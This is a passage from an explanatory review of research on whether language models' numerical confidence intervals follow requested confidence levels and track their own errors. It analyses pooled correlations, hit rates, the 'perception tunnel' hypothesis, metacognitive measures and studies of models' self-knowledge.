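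None of these studies measured the correlation within types of question, on a suitable scale, and compared it with a permutation baseline, so they can't show how often a sound test finds a correlation near zero. The less careful tests usually found a positive correlation. The possible exceptions are the finance and jobs questions in *OpenEstimate*, where a correlation near zero would be unsurprising even for a good forecaster.

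Qin and Andriushchenko's data would allow a much better test. The data include medians, and with 1,000 questions the margin of error for each model would be about ±0.06.

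## Whether width follows the confidence level requested

The studies above fix the confidence level and compare different questions. A researcher can also keep the question the same and change the level, for example by asking for a 60% interval and then a 95% interval for the silver deficit. If the forecaster's beliefs follow a bell curve, the 95% interval should be 2.33 times as wide as the 60% one, because 95% of the curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre and 60% lies within 0.84.

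A forecaster's interval widths can follow the requested confidence level without tracking her errors, or track her errors without following the level. If she gives her estimate plus or minus 10% for every 60% interval and plus or minus 23% for every 95% interval, her widths follow the level perfectly, but she may have no idea which questions are hard. Another forecaster's widths might track her errors, with intervals four times as wide on hard questions as on easy ones, but stay the same for a given question whatever level a researcher requests.

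### Two models at five levels

In *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) ran this second test on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. They used questions with numerical answers: 3,262 about company finances (FinQA), 2,058 from medical exams and 1,606 from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. One medical question was how many doses of an oral typhoid vaccine doctors recommend. The models gave a lower and an upper bound for each question at confidence levels of 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, five times at each level. Half the prompts also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

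The researchers then computed Pearson's correlation between the requested confidence level and interval length over all questions in a dataset. It was between −0.009 and 0.012 in all twelve combinations of model, dataset and prompt. They also tried giving the models hints, averaging several intervals, and having GPT-4o-mini review its own answers, but the correlation stayed within 0.02 of zero.

Bahaj and colleagues suggest that the models may not understand the concept of confidence, or may be unable to adjust their confidence when a prompt tells them to. They favour the second explanation because of a result in their appendix, where they divide each interval's length by the larger of its bounds in absolute value. By this measure, intervals were longest on the financial questions, shorter on the medical ones and shortest on MMLU, with GPT-4o-mini averaging around 0.6, 0.45 and 0.3. Its hit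 rates were 18%, 60% and 68%, so its intervals were relatively longer where it did worse. The researchers conclude that the models have some awareness of how hard a task is but can't follow an instruction about confidence.

The comparison uses three datasets that contain different kinds of numbers. The relative length can't exceed 1 for a positive quantity, but an interval from −5% to 10% for a change in revenue has a relative length of 1.5. Financial questions have more answers that could be negative, which could increase the relative length of their intervals even if the model were no less certain. The prompt also told the models to give wider intervals when they were less sure.

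### What a pooled correlation can detect

The correlation of zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the answers to the questions are on very different scales. Suppose a forecaster widens her intervals just as a normal distribution requires. As the confidence level rises from 60% to 95%, the width of her interval might grow from 2 to 4.7 for a number of vaccine doses, and from $1 billion to $2.3 billion for a company's revenue. When these widths are pooled, the level explains almost none of their variation, because nearly all of it comes from the difference in scale between the two questions.

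To calculate the size of this effect, write her width as

width = k × S

where S is the scale of the question and k is the bell-curve multiplier for the level: 0.84, 1.04, 1.28, 1.64 and 1.96 for the five levels. (These are half-widths, but doubling them all changes nothing.) Let v be the coefficient of variation of S, its standard deviation divided by its mean. Every question appears at every level, so k and S are independent. Then:

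- The covariance of level and width is mean(S) times the covariance of level and k.
- The variance of width is mean(S)² × [variance(k) + v² × mean(k²)].

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations cancels mean(S) and gives

r = correlation(level, k) × SD(k) / √(variance(k) + v² × mean(k²))

For these five levels, the correlation between level and k is 0.98, the standard deviation of k is 0.405, its variance is 0.164 and the mean of k² is 1.99. If all questions have the same scale (v = 0), r is 0.98. If v = 1, it falls to 0.27. If v = 10,

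r = 0.98 × 0.405 / √(0.164 + 199) ≈ 0.03

A forecaster who does exactly what the prompt asks would therefore get a correlation of 0.03.

The actual datasets are probably even less favourable. Bahaj and colleagues report that the financial answers have a mean of about $0.11 billion and a maximum of $81 billion. Even if the other 3,261 answers were identical, that one answer would make the standard deviation about 13 times the mean. The table gives this minimum ratio for each dataset, along with the correlation that someone who followed the instructions perfectly would get if their widths were proportional to the answers.

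| Dataset | Coefficient of variation of the answers, at least | Correlation for a perfect follower, at most | Correlations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 13 | 0.022 | −0.009 to 0.003 |
| Medical | 33 | 0.008 | −0.005 to 0.012 |
| MMLU | 20 | 0.014 | −0.007 to 0.003 |

The reported values also varied between runs, with standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.014, so the noise is about as large as the largest signal the test could have picked up. On the medical questions, GPT-4o-mini's correlations of 0.010 and 0.012 are slightly above the perfect follower's. (Widths that vary less than the answers do would allow a higher correlation, but the answers alone don't show how much the widths varied.)

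Taking logarithms helps less here than it does with outliers in the width–error correlation. If log widths have a standard deviation of 2 across questions, a model that follows the level perfectly still gets a correlation of only about 0.15. It is better to divide each question's width at 95% by its width at 60% and take the median of these ratios. A median near 2.33 would mean that the model follows the level, and a median near 1 would mean that it ignores the level.

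### What the hit rates add

This objection doesn't apply to the hit rates, because they don't depend on the size of the numbers. The table shows them for the prompts without step-by-step reasoning. The last column shows what the hit rate at 95% confidence would be, given the rate at 60%, if errors followed a bell curve and the model made its intervals 2.33 times as wide.

| Dataset | Model | 60% level | 80% level | 95% level | Expected at 95% |
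|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.4% | 6.5% | 6.2% | 17% |
| Financial | GPT-4o-mini | 17.0% | 18.3% | 21.1% | 38% |
| Medical | GPT-3.5-turbo | 49.4% | 48.9% | 48.3% | 88% |
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | 60.4% | 60.6% | 60.3% | 95% |
| MMLU | GPT-3.5-turbo | 60.0% | 59.3% | 59.4% | 95% |
| MMLU | GPT-4o-mini | 68.9% | 68.1% | 67.1% | 98% |

In nine of the twelve conditions, including those with step-by-step reasoning, the models' intervals contained the true value slightly less often when the models were asked for 95% confidence than for 60%. Extending both ends of an interval can't exclude a value it already contained, so any widening must have been small or offset by worse placement of the intervals.

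Widths can change even when coverage barely does, however. In one comparison in *Predictive Credit* (2026), a study of whether scientific explanations improve forecasts of experiments, the average interval width doubled from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points, while coverage rose only from 59.2% to 61.3%. If errors followed a bell curve, doubling every interval would have raised coverage to about 91%. Coverage can stay flat if most misses are very large, or if the extra width goes to questions that the intervals already covered. Large misses are likely in factual recall, where a model often either recalls the number or has nothing to base an estimate on. They are even more likely on the financial questions, because these come from a dataset about company reports, and the parts of the prompt that Bahaj and colleagues list don't include those reports.

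Relative length helps to settle this because it also removes the effect of the quantity's size. For each model and prompt, the average relative length varies little across the confidence levels. GPT-3.5-turbo's averages on the medical questions, for example, range from about 0.40 to 0.44. An interval of plus or minus 25% around its centre has a relative length of 0.40, and one of plus or minus 28% has 0.44. If the first interval widened as a bell curve does between 60% and 95% confidence, it would reach plus or minus 58%, with a relative length of 0.74. The widths therefore stayed nearly constant, at least in this condition, and the conclusion that the models largely didn't adjust width to the requested level is probably right, even though the correlation can't support it.

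The clearest exception is GPT-4o-mini on the financial questions, where the hit rate rose from 17.0% to 21.1%. Assuming a bell curve, this corresponds to intervals about 25% wider, when they should have been 133% wider. The pooled correlation for this condition was −0.002, so it did not reflect the one case in the table where the model seems to have responded to the requested level. With step-by-step reasoning, the hit rate rose less, from 19.8% to 21.5%.

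### Coverage near 65% at every high level

Epstein and colleagues tested higher confidence levels (90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8%) in FermiEval, mainly on GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small version of Grok. The models answered estimation questions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). Coverage stayed roughly constant as the requested level rose. For GPT-4o-mini, it was 63% at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. If the model's errors were normally distributed and it had widened its intervals correctly between the 90% and 99% levels, coverage at 99% would have been 84%.

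The models had to give both bounds as whole powers of ten, which may have hidden some small adjustments. A 90% interval from 10⁵ to 10⁶ should grow to about 10^4.7 to 10^6.3 at the 99% level, but rounding to the nearest power gives 10⁵ to 10⁶ again. Wider intervals don't have this problem. For example, 10⁴ to 10⁶ should become about 10^3.4 to 10^6.6, which rounds to 10³ and 10⁷.

The interval scores suggest that rounding isn't the main explanation. The penalty for each unit of distance outside the interval is ten times as large at the 99% level as at the 90% level, so if a model gave identical intervals at both, its average score would rise slightly less than tenfold. For an ideal forecaster with normally distributed errors, it would rise by a factor of only 1.4. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 27.9 to 237.6, a factor of 8.5. Claude's rose by a factor of 10.4 and Grok's by 11, so these two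 models' 99% intervals must have missed by more on average than their 90% intervals. A few answers that were wrong by many powers of ten could account for much of this.

Epstein and colleagues also built intervals from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers, instead of asking it for bounds. They asked GPT-4o-mini for a single whole-number exponent and recorded the probabilities of its 20 most likely first tokens (the units of text a model produces one at a time). They rescaled the probabilities of the possible exponents to sum to 1, added exponents from most to least likely until their total probability passed the requested level, and used the lowest and highest exponents added as the bounds. For example, if the model gives 10⁵ a probability of 60%, 10⁶ 25%, 10⁴ 10% and 10⁷ 5%, the 90% interval is 10⁴ to 10⁶ and the 99% interval is 10⁴ to 10⁷.

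| Nominal level | Coverage of stated intervals | Coverage of token-probability intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The model's probabilities contained more uncertainty than its stated intervals did. But the researchers, not the model, converted each level into a width, using a rule under which a higher level can never produce a narrower interval. The result therefore doesn't show that the model can follow a requested level. With the wider intervals, the average interval score got worse at the 90% level, from 27.9 to 33.3, but improved at 95% and 99%, where the score penalizes misses more.

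*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) describes probes, small models that read another model's internal activity, trained to predict the spread of the numbers a language model would produce if it answered repeatedly. The probes' 50%, 90% and 95% intervals each contained close to the stated share of those answers. These intervals measure how much the model's answers vary, which need not match how far they are from the truth.

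Epstein and colleagues calculated a separate additive conformal correction for each confidence level, which brought the intervals' actual coverage close to the level requested. The average score fell by about 25% at the 90% level and 59% at the 99% level. The corrected intervals do widen as the level rises, but the calibration questions alone determine by how much.

### Do models see only part of their own distribution?

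To explain the flat coverage, Epstein and colleagues propose that a model has a reasonable distribution of possible answers but perceives only a slice of it each time it responds. They call this a perception tunnel. The slice contains a fixed share β of the total probability, and its position varies at random between responses. The model then reports the interval that would be correct if the slice were the whole distribution.

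A 90% interval for the slice contains 90% of β. If the full distribution is well calibrated, then

coverage = β × nominal level

With β = 0.65, the formula predicts coverage of 58.5% at the 90% level, 61.8% at 95%, 64.4% at 99% and 64.9% at 99.8%, which is nearly flat, as in FermiEval. But it predicts 39% at the 60% level, so coverage should rise steeply between 60% and 95%. Bahaj and colleagues found no such rise. GPT-4o-mini's hit rate on medical questions was 60.3% at the 95% level, which implies a β of 0.63 and a hit rate of 38% at the 60% level. The actual rate at that level was 60.4%. A simpler explanation for both studies is that models tend to give intervals of a certain width, whatever level is requested.

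Under this hypothesis, if the slice moves between responses, a researcher may be able to correct the interval by asking for a 90% interval many times, then taking the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds. Epstein and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, these percentiles converge on the correct bounds for the full distribution, whatever the value of β.

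Bahaj and colleagues combined three of GPT-4o-mini's intervals for each question, using the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound. At the 95% level, this raised the hit rate on medical questions from 60% to 71%, compared with the 79% the tunnel model predicts. On financial questions, the rate rose from 21% to 36%, compared with a predicted 60%. The intervals evidently vary between responses, but either by less than the hypothesis requires or around a distribution that is itself very inaccurate.

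In an appendix, Epstein and colleagues add a second version of the idea, in which written reasoning commits the model to one line of thought and makes it overconfident in the result. But Hobor and colleagues found that more reasoning doesn't always narrow intervals.

### Newer models respond, but too little

Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals on their forecasting questions. The models received background information but couldn't search for articles. All three widened their intervals as the confidence level rose, but not enough, so coverage was below the nominal level each time and the shortfall grew with the level.

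For GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5, the average interval score on a logarithmic scale improved at higher confidence levels, which suggests that the intervals widened substantially. Under the paper's formula, the penalty for each unit of distance outside the interval doubles between the 90% and 95% levels, so the score can improve only if the average distance falls by more than half. Gemini 3 Pro's score got worse at higher levels, but an ideal forecaster's would too.

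A separate test compared prompts that asked for a 90% interval with prompts that named no level. Naming the level raised GPT-5.4's coverage from 68% to 75% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 67% to 74%. If the errors follow a bell curve, both changes correspond to intervals about 15% wider.

The contrast with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini may reflect progress in the models, but the questions also differ. Errors in news forecasts can be moderate, so a wider interval often captures the true value, whereas a model that fails to recall a medical fact may miss by far more than any reasonable widening would cover. Nobody has tested the old and new models on the same questions at the same confidence levels.

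Good coverage at one confidence level doesn't show that a model adjusts its intervals to the level requested. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), five models' 80% intervals contained 75% to 83% of the results, and GPT-5.1's contained 65%. Wider intervals in that study also helped to identify the less predictable results. But a model whose interval for each question stayed the same width at every requested level would look well calibrated at whichever level happened to match those widths, and overprecise at any higher one.

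### Fixing the width and asking for the probability

Researchers can also reverse the test by fixing the range and asking the model how likely that range is to contain the answer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 11 models. Each model received a person's sex and minimum age, guessed the person's age at death, and stated the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the correct age. The researchers calculated the true probabilities from US life tables.

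Average stated confidence rose from 34% for the 1-year range to 81% for the 20-year range, while the true probability rose from 10% to 92%. The correlation between stated and true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six, which included GPT-4o. The twentyfold difference between the ranges makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Still, models that gave wider ranges higher probabilities must connect width with confidence, which counts against the first of Bahaj and colleagues' two readings, at least for these models.

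The two kinds of test give inconsistent results. The average answers about lifespan imply that a model would have to make its range 20 times as wide to raise its confidence from 34% to 81%, whereas a bell curve requires a factor of about three. A model that built intervals from the same beliefs would therefore widen them too much as the requested confidence level rose, but models that state intervals directly widen them too little or not at all.

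Psychologists have found a similar inconsistency in people, who give intervals of much the same width whether the instructions call for 50%, 90% or 99% confidence. *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain* (Teigen and Jørgensen, 2005) reports that when people then judge their own ranges, they don't believe the confidence level that the instructions specified.

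## Does a near-zero correlation show that a model lacks a sense of its own uncertainty?

Suppose a researcher tests a model on 1,000 questions, follows a sound procedure, and finds almost no correlation between interval width and error. It is tempting to conclude that the model doesn't know what it doesn't know. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The model's error scale varies across the questions.
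2. The correlation between width and error is near zero even after the researcher allows for artefacts and noise.
3. The width states the model's uncertainty.
4. A model with a usable sense of its uncertainty would show it in the width.

If all four are true, the model has no usable sense of its uncertainty on these questions. If only the first two are true, the result applies to the widths the model reports and leaves open what other information the model has.

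The phrase "a sense of its uncertainty" also needs a definition, because researchers don't share one. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani et al., 2026) surveys work on whether models can monitor and regulate their own processing. Some of the studies it covers use the word "metacognition" only when a model judges its competence from its internal representations, while others use it for any model that reviews and revises an answer. Here, a sense of uncertainty means information inside the model that separates its more accurate answers from its less accurate ones. That information is usable if it can affect the model's output. This definition doesn't require the model to be conscious.

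### Could the widths have tracked anything?

The error scale almost certainly varies across questions in a mixed test. Average errors on Brenne and Meske's eight questions ranged from about 1% to over 100%. But the scale may vary so little in a narrow test, such as one about salaries alone, that even an ideal forecaster would get a low correlation.

A harder problem is that errors can vary for reasons a model cannot detect. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, point out that models learn from text that is partly false, so they can be as sure of a mistake as of a fact. Suppose half the population figures a model has learned come from current sources and half from outdated ones, and the model cannot tell which are which. Its errors will be much larger for the outdated half, but it can do no better than give both halves the same relative width.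 The correlation could then be zero even if the model knew its own uncertainty perfectly.

A researcher can check whether anything else predicts the size of the errors, such as the type of question, another model's widths, or the variation in the model's own repeated answers. If one of these does, some differences in error size were predictable and the widths did not reflect them. If none does, the near-zero correlation is weak evidence that the model lacks a sense of its own uncertainty.

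The second premise is easier to establish. Most of the artefacts described earlier raise the correlation, so if it is near zero after correction, the true relationship is probably not strong. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is also small. If the true correlation is 0.05 on questions where an ideal forecaster would get 0.41, the correlation between log width and log error scale is only 0.12, which indicates poor self-knowledge, at least as expressed in the widths.

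Default answers are a greater problem for interpreting a near-zero correlation, because a model may report about the same confidence every time. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models' guesses about writers' ages and correlated their stated confidence with whether they were right. The correlation was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 over 324 answers, and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 5.2. The paper argues that a model with nearly constant confidence can't produce a strong correlation, however reliable it is.

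A narrow range of stated values does not by itself weaken a correlation, because correlation ignores the size of the differences. A model that stated a confidence of 88 for every wrong answer and 89 for every right one would have a correlation of 1. A narrow range weakens the correlation only when rounding, habit or random variation is large compared with the real differences. The distribution of widths is therefore worth checking before interpreting a correlation. If three-quarters of the relative widths are identical, the correlation mostly reflects a default width.

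### Does the width state the model's uncertainty?

The best argument for the third premise is that the only stated purpose of the 90% interval in the prompt is to express uncertainty. Models also often adjust the interval sensibly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, gave much wider relative intervals for daily blood donations than for Disney+ subscribers.

A model can report its uncertainty out of habit, such as by writing "95" whenever it is asked for its confidence, without drawing on any sense of how uncertain it is. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined how six models use a confidence scale from 0 to 100. For every model, the three most common values made up more than 78% of responses, and the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. Models whose answers were more concentrated also tended to have less informative confidence. A habit of adding and subtracting 10% to form an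 interval would likewise make the interval's width less informative about the model's error.

A model's stated confidence may also measure its willingness to answer, which is close to uncertainty but different from it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would commit to an answer or abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was right. One of its prompts defined 0 as almost no chance of being correct and 100 as total certainty. An interval's width might likewise reflect how willing the model is to give a figure, which could differ from how far off the figure is likely to be.

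Asking a model for a number can change what the researcher wants to measure. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters over 800 conversations. They trained probes on the models' internal activity to detect four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. At each turn they asked the model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9 and compared the rating with the probe's reading before and after the question.

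Asking the question moved the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and asking an unrelated question about the length of the last response moved it just as far. Where the rating and the probe were clearly related, the reading before the question explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, and the reading after it explained about 14%. The ratings weren't specific either, since the rating was more strongly linked to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state.

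These results are about mood-like states, so they don't show that requests for intervals have the same problem. Researchers can also compare intervals with true values, while nobody knows how happy a model is. But the study shows that a numerical self-report can depend on a model's internal state and still be a poor measure of the state that existed before the question.

If a model's interval widths come from habit, they don't help a user decide which answers to double-check, even if the model has some information about its errors. But in that case, a near-zero correlation between width and error doesn't show that the model lacks this information.

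### Measures for right-or-wrong answers

Most evidence about unreported information comes from questions with right or wrong answers. For these questions, the usual counterpart of the width–error correlation is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To draw the curve, a researcher accepts only the answers above a confidence threshold, then records the share of all correct answers accepted and the share of all wrong answers accepted. She repeats this for every threshold and plots one share against the other.

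The area under the curve (AUROC) equals the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so a researcher can also find it by counting pairs. Suppose three correct answers have confidences of 90, 80 and 60, and two wrong ones have 70 and 50. The correct answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

Like a width–error correlation, AUROC has a ceiling below 1 when luck affects the results. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 60% chance on the rest, and it knows these chances exactly. Its AUROC is 0.70, which is at the top of the range (0.5 to 0.7) that *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) treats as a sign of low to marginal ability.

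Metacognitive efficiency is an attempt to correct for how well the model does the task. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, recommend a version from psychology for tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. It uses two quantities:

- d′ measures how well the model tells the two kinds of sentence apart, in standard deviations of the evidence.
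- Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings, if she based her confidence on all the evidence behind her answers.

Efficiency is then

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

If a model has a d′ of 2 but its confidence ratings match those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.2, its M-ratio is 0.6. The M-ratio is much like a width–error correlation divided by its ceiling. Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on judging sentiment, telling spoken from written sentences, and detecting a missing "the". Every M-ratio was above 0.5 and below 1, so the models' confidence was informative but didn't reflect all the available evidence.

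Cacioli explains that the M-ratio doesn't work for open questions because they don't offer a choice between two alternatives. The same is true of interval questions. Cacioli instead calculates how much knowing a model's confidence reduces the uncertainty about whether its answer is right. For four small models answering trivia questions, with confidence measured by the probabilities they assigned to their own words, the reduction was 15% to 30%.

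### Information that doesn't reach the report

There are good reasons to believe the fourth premise. The same network produces the estimate and the bounds, the prompt asks for the uncertainty, and answering honestly requires no special skill beyond choosing two numbers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that internal confidence signals affect whether a model answers or abstains. If a model can use such a signal to abstain, it would be odd for the signal to have no influence on its intervals.

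Yet models often contain information that their stated confidence leaves out. In FermiEval, intervals built from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities had much higher coverage than the intervals it stated. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a similar gap in small models. Under a simple prompt, they state almost the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, while their token probabilities separate right from wrong answers substantially better. The paper calls this a readout failure, meaning that the signal exists in the model but is missing from its stated confidence. The paper's planned attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state confidence that reflects this signal failed, and only a later variation succeeded.

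*Causal Evidence* looked for the source of both stated and token-based confidence in Gemma 3 27B's internal activity just before it answered multiple-choice questions. This activity explained 27% of the variation in stated confidence beyond what token-based confidence explained, and 45% of the variation in token-based confidence beyond what stated confidence explained. The paper concludes that each measure reflects only part of a richer internal state.

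However, a richer state isn't necessarily more accurate. The same activity predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for token-based confidence. A researcher who finds a hidden confidence signal therefore has to show that it predicts errors. This signal also appeared only after the model had read the answer options, which interval questions don't have.

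The agreement between a model's stated and token-based confidence may depend largely on how the model uses the scale. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the spread and average of the two sets of scores predicted their agreement more consistently than the model's family or size did. More varied scores could improve the correlation between the two sets while widening the absolute gap between them, just as a forecaster can rank questions correctly while exaggerating the differences.

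Variation across repeated answers also contains information that a model doesn't report. In an exploratory study posted online, an engineer asked four models for the total playing time in a season of eight sports leagues, from American football to Finnish women's basketball. Each model answered five times per league, in separate conversations with web search, and the engineer later repeated the process. The average stated confidence in each set of five answers explained 2% of the variation in accuracy, while the consistency of the five answers explained 94%. The other half of the study's 640 questions asked for the winning score in each league's final, without web search. When the engineer excluded cases in which a model declined to answer these questions, the share explained by consistency rose to 99.5%.

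Such a close fit is partly arithmetic, because the same five answers determine both accuracy and consistency. If four answers are right and the fifth is 10% too high, average accuracy is 98% and consistency is about 96%. If the fifth is 30% too high, the figures are 94% and about 88%. Points like these lie almost on a straight line whatever caused the error. The study also used only one type of main question, and most of the answers were very accurate. The clearest exceptions were the dangerous cases, in which a model gave nearly the same wrong answer each time. A better test would measure consistency on one set of answers and error on another.

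### What training can and can't reveal

If a model has information about its errors that it doesn't report, training might teach it to do so. Park and colleagues tried this with trivia questions. In one conversation the model answered the question, and in a separate one it said whether it knew the answer. They then changed the model's weights at random many times, scored each variant, and moved the weights towards the variants that scored best. A variant earned one point for answering correctly and another if its claim about whether it knew the answer matched whether it had answered correctly.

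The table gives the share of "yes" responses to the question of whether the model knew, calculated from the rates Park and colleagues report. Their measure of self-knowledge, also a kind of d′, converts the two shares into standard deviations on a bell curve and subtracts one from the other.

| Model | "Yes" when its answer was right | "Yes" when its answer was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
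| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B, before training | 20% | 19% | 0.04 |
| Gemma 3 4B, after training | 69% | 33% | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, before training | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after training | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |

Before training, Gemma's self-assessments were almost useless as a guide to what it knew. Training on trivia questions raised its d′ to the level of much larger models, which would be hard to explain if the model had no information about what it knew. The improvement also carried over to other datasets and languages. Park and colleagues first taught a model fictional facts and then trained its self-assessment only on real trivia. Its self-assessment improved on the fictional facts too, so it hadn't simply memorised which questions it could answer.

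Still, training could have created some of the ability instead of revealing it. The scoring also rewarded correct answers, and Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy rose from 36% to 51%, so training changed the model's answers as well as its reports.

To examine what models learn from such training, Yax and colleagues asked ten open models to predict, before answering, their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The average correlation between stated confidence and accuracy on the test questions was 0.04 without training and 0.73 after training.

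These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the untrained models stated a number, while a probe read the trained models' predictions from their internal activity. The training also left the adapted networks unable to answer questions, so it didn't produce a model that could both answer and assess itself. The 0.73 isn't comparable with a width–error correlation either, because "accuracy" here is the probability that the model assigned to the correct option. That measure removes the luck of a single answer, which limits how high a width–error correlation can be.

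The trained predictions reflected both the model's accuracy and its consistency, which is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, right or wrong. They tracked accuracy more closely on questions similar to the training material, and consistency more closely on unfamiliar subjects. For example, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions on medical questions had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training ones, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.84.

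Yax and colleagues liken the use of consistency to first-person knowledge, because the model reads a property of its own state. They liken the learned accuracy to third-person knowledge, which an observer could get from the model's past results. Only the use of consistency transferred well to new subjects, but it fails when a model reliably chooses the same wrong answer. They tested fairly small models that answered without reasoning, so larger models may behave differently.

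For the fourth premise, a width–error correlation near zero is therefore compatible with useful information inside the model. It is harder to tell whether the model has a *usable* sense of uncertainty. If a researcher needs new training or access to internal activity to extract the information, the model as released doesn't use it in its intervals, although it might use it elsewhere, such as when deciding whether to abstain.

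### Visible difficulty

A positive correlation doesn't show that a model has a sense of its own uncertainty either, because some questions are harder for everyone. Most people would give a wider range for the cost of rebuilding the New York subway than for next quarter's subscribers to a streaming service, and a wider range would be right whoever was answering. A model that does the same can judge how hard a question is, which is useful, but it may have no access to what it knows.

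Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tested how well the question alone predicts whether a model will answer correctly (*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*). They gave the text of each question to a language model with 22.7 million parameters, too small to hold much factual knowledge, and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The classifier had no access to Llama's internal activity, yet its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

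Several simple cues made this possible. A model may do well on science and badly on history, so the subject alone helps predict its errors. Yes-or-no questions are easier to get right by guessing. Some datasets also mark correct answers as wrong, for example by accepting only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field. A classifier can learn which kinds of question have this fault.

Seo and colleagues then kept the subjects in the test set out of the training set. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the AUROC of the question-only classifier fell from 0.83 to 0.58, and that of a classifier using Llama's internal activity fell from 0.89 to 0.70. Most of the original performance therefore didn't require any information about Llama. But the gap between the two classifiers roughly doubled, so some of the information in Llama's activity was probably specific to Llama.

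The same problem affects the positive results from Brenne and Meske's eight questions and from QuantSightBench.

### Comparing a model with other models

One test of self-knowledge is whether a model's uncertainty predicts its own errors better than another model's uncertainty does. Researchers have run this test on answers scored as right or wrong, with mixed results.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly, without showing them its answer. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When the models could also see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both its own answers and Llama's, probably because Qwen knew more of the correct answers. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their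 own correctness.

The 77.6% and 78.2% are weak evidence for this, however. Llama answered about 78.3% of the questions correctly, so predicting "correct" every time would have done about as well, and the two figures show little about which model has better self-knowledge. The paper's other comparisons also support the claim, and not all of them have this problem.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found another reason why such comparisons can miss self-knowledge. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In their tests, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Internal activity in Gemma that predicts Gemma's failures therefore also predicts Llama's fairly well.

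They therefore trained classifiers on all the questions but compared them only on those that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activity now predicted its success better than another model's did, for all three main models and all three datasets. The advantage was small. When they added a 32-billion-parameter model to the comparison, the gain in AUROC was 0.015 to 0.034 on two of the datasets. There was no advantage in mathematics.

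Choosing questions this way also handicaps the other model's classifier, because anything it has learned about that model's own success leads to wrong predictions on these questions. This exaggerates the advantage, though the handicap suggests that each model's activity contains some information specific to that model. A difference between facts and mathematics would make sense, because whether a model remembers a fact depends on what it happened to learn, while a difficult calculation tends to be difficult for every model.

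*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found an advantage for self-knowledge in a different task, predicting how a model will behave on other questions. A model's explanations of its own answers helped more with this than explanations from other models that had given the same answers, even when those models were stronger. However, a model might know what it will do without knowing whether it will be right.

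A similar test would work for interval widths, and none of the interval studies discussed here reports one. Suppose models A and B answer the same questions, with widths w_A and w_B and errors e_A and e_B. For each question, a researcher calculates

- the difference in log width, log w_A − log w_B
- the difference in log error, log e_A − log e_B

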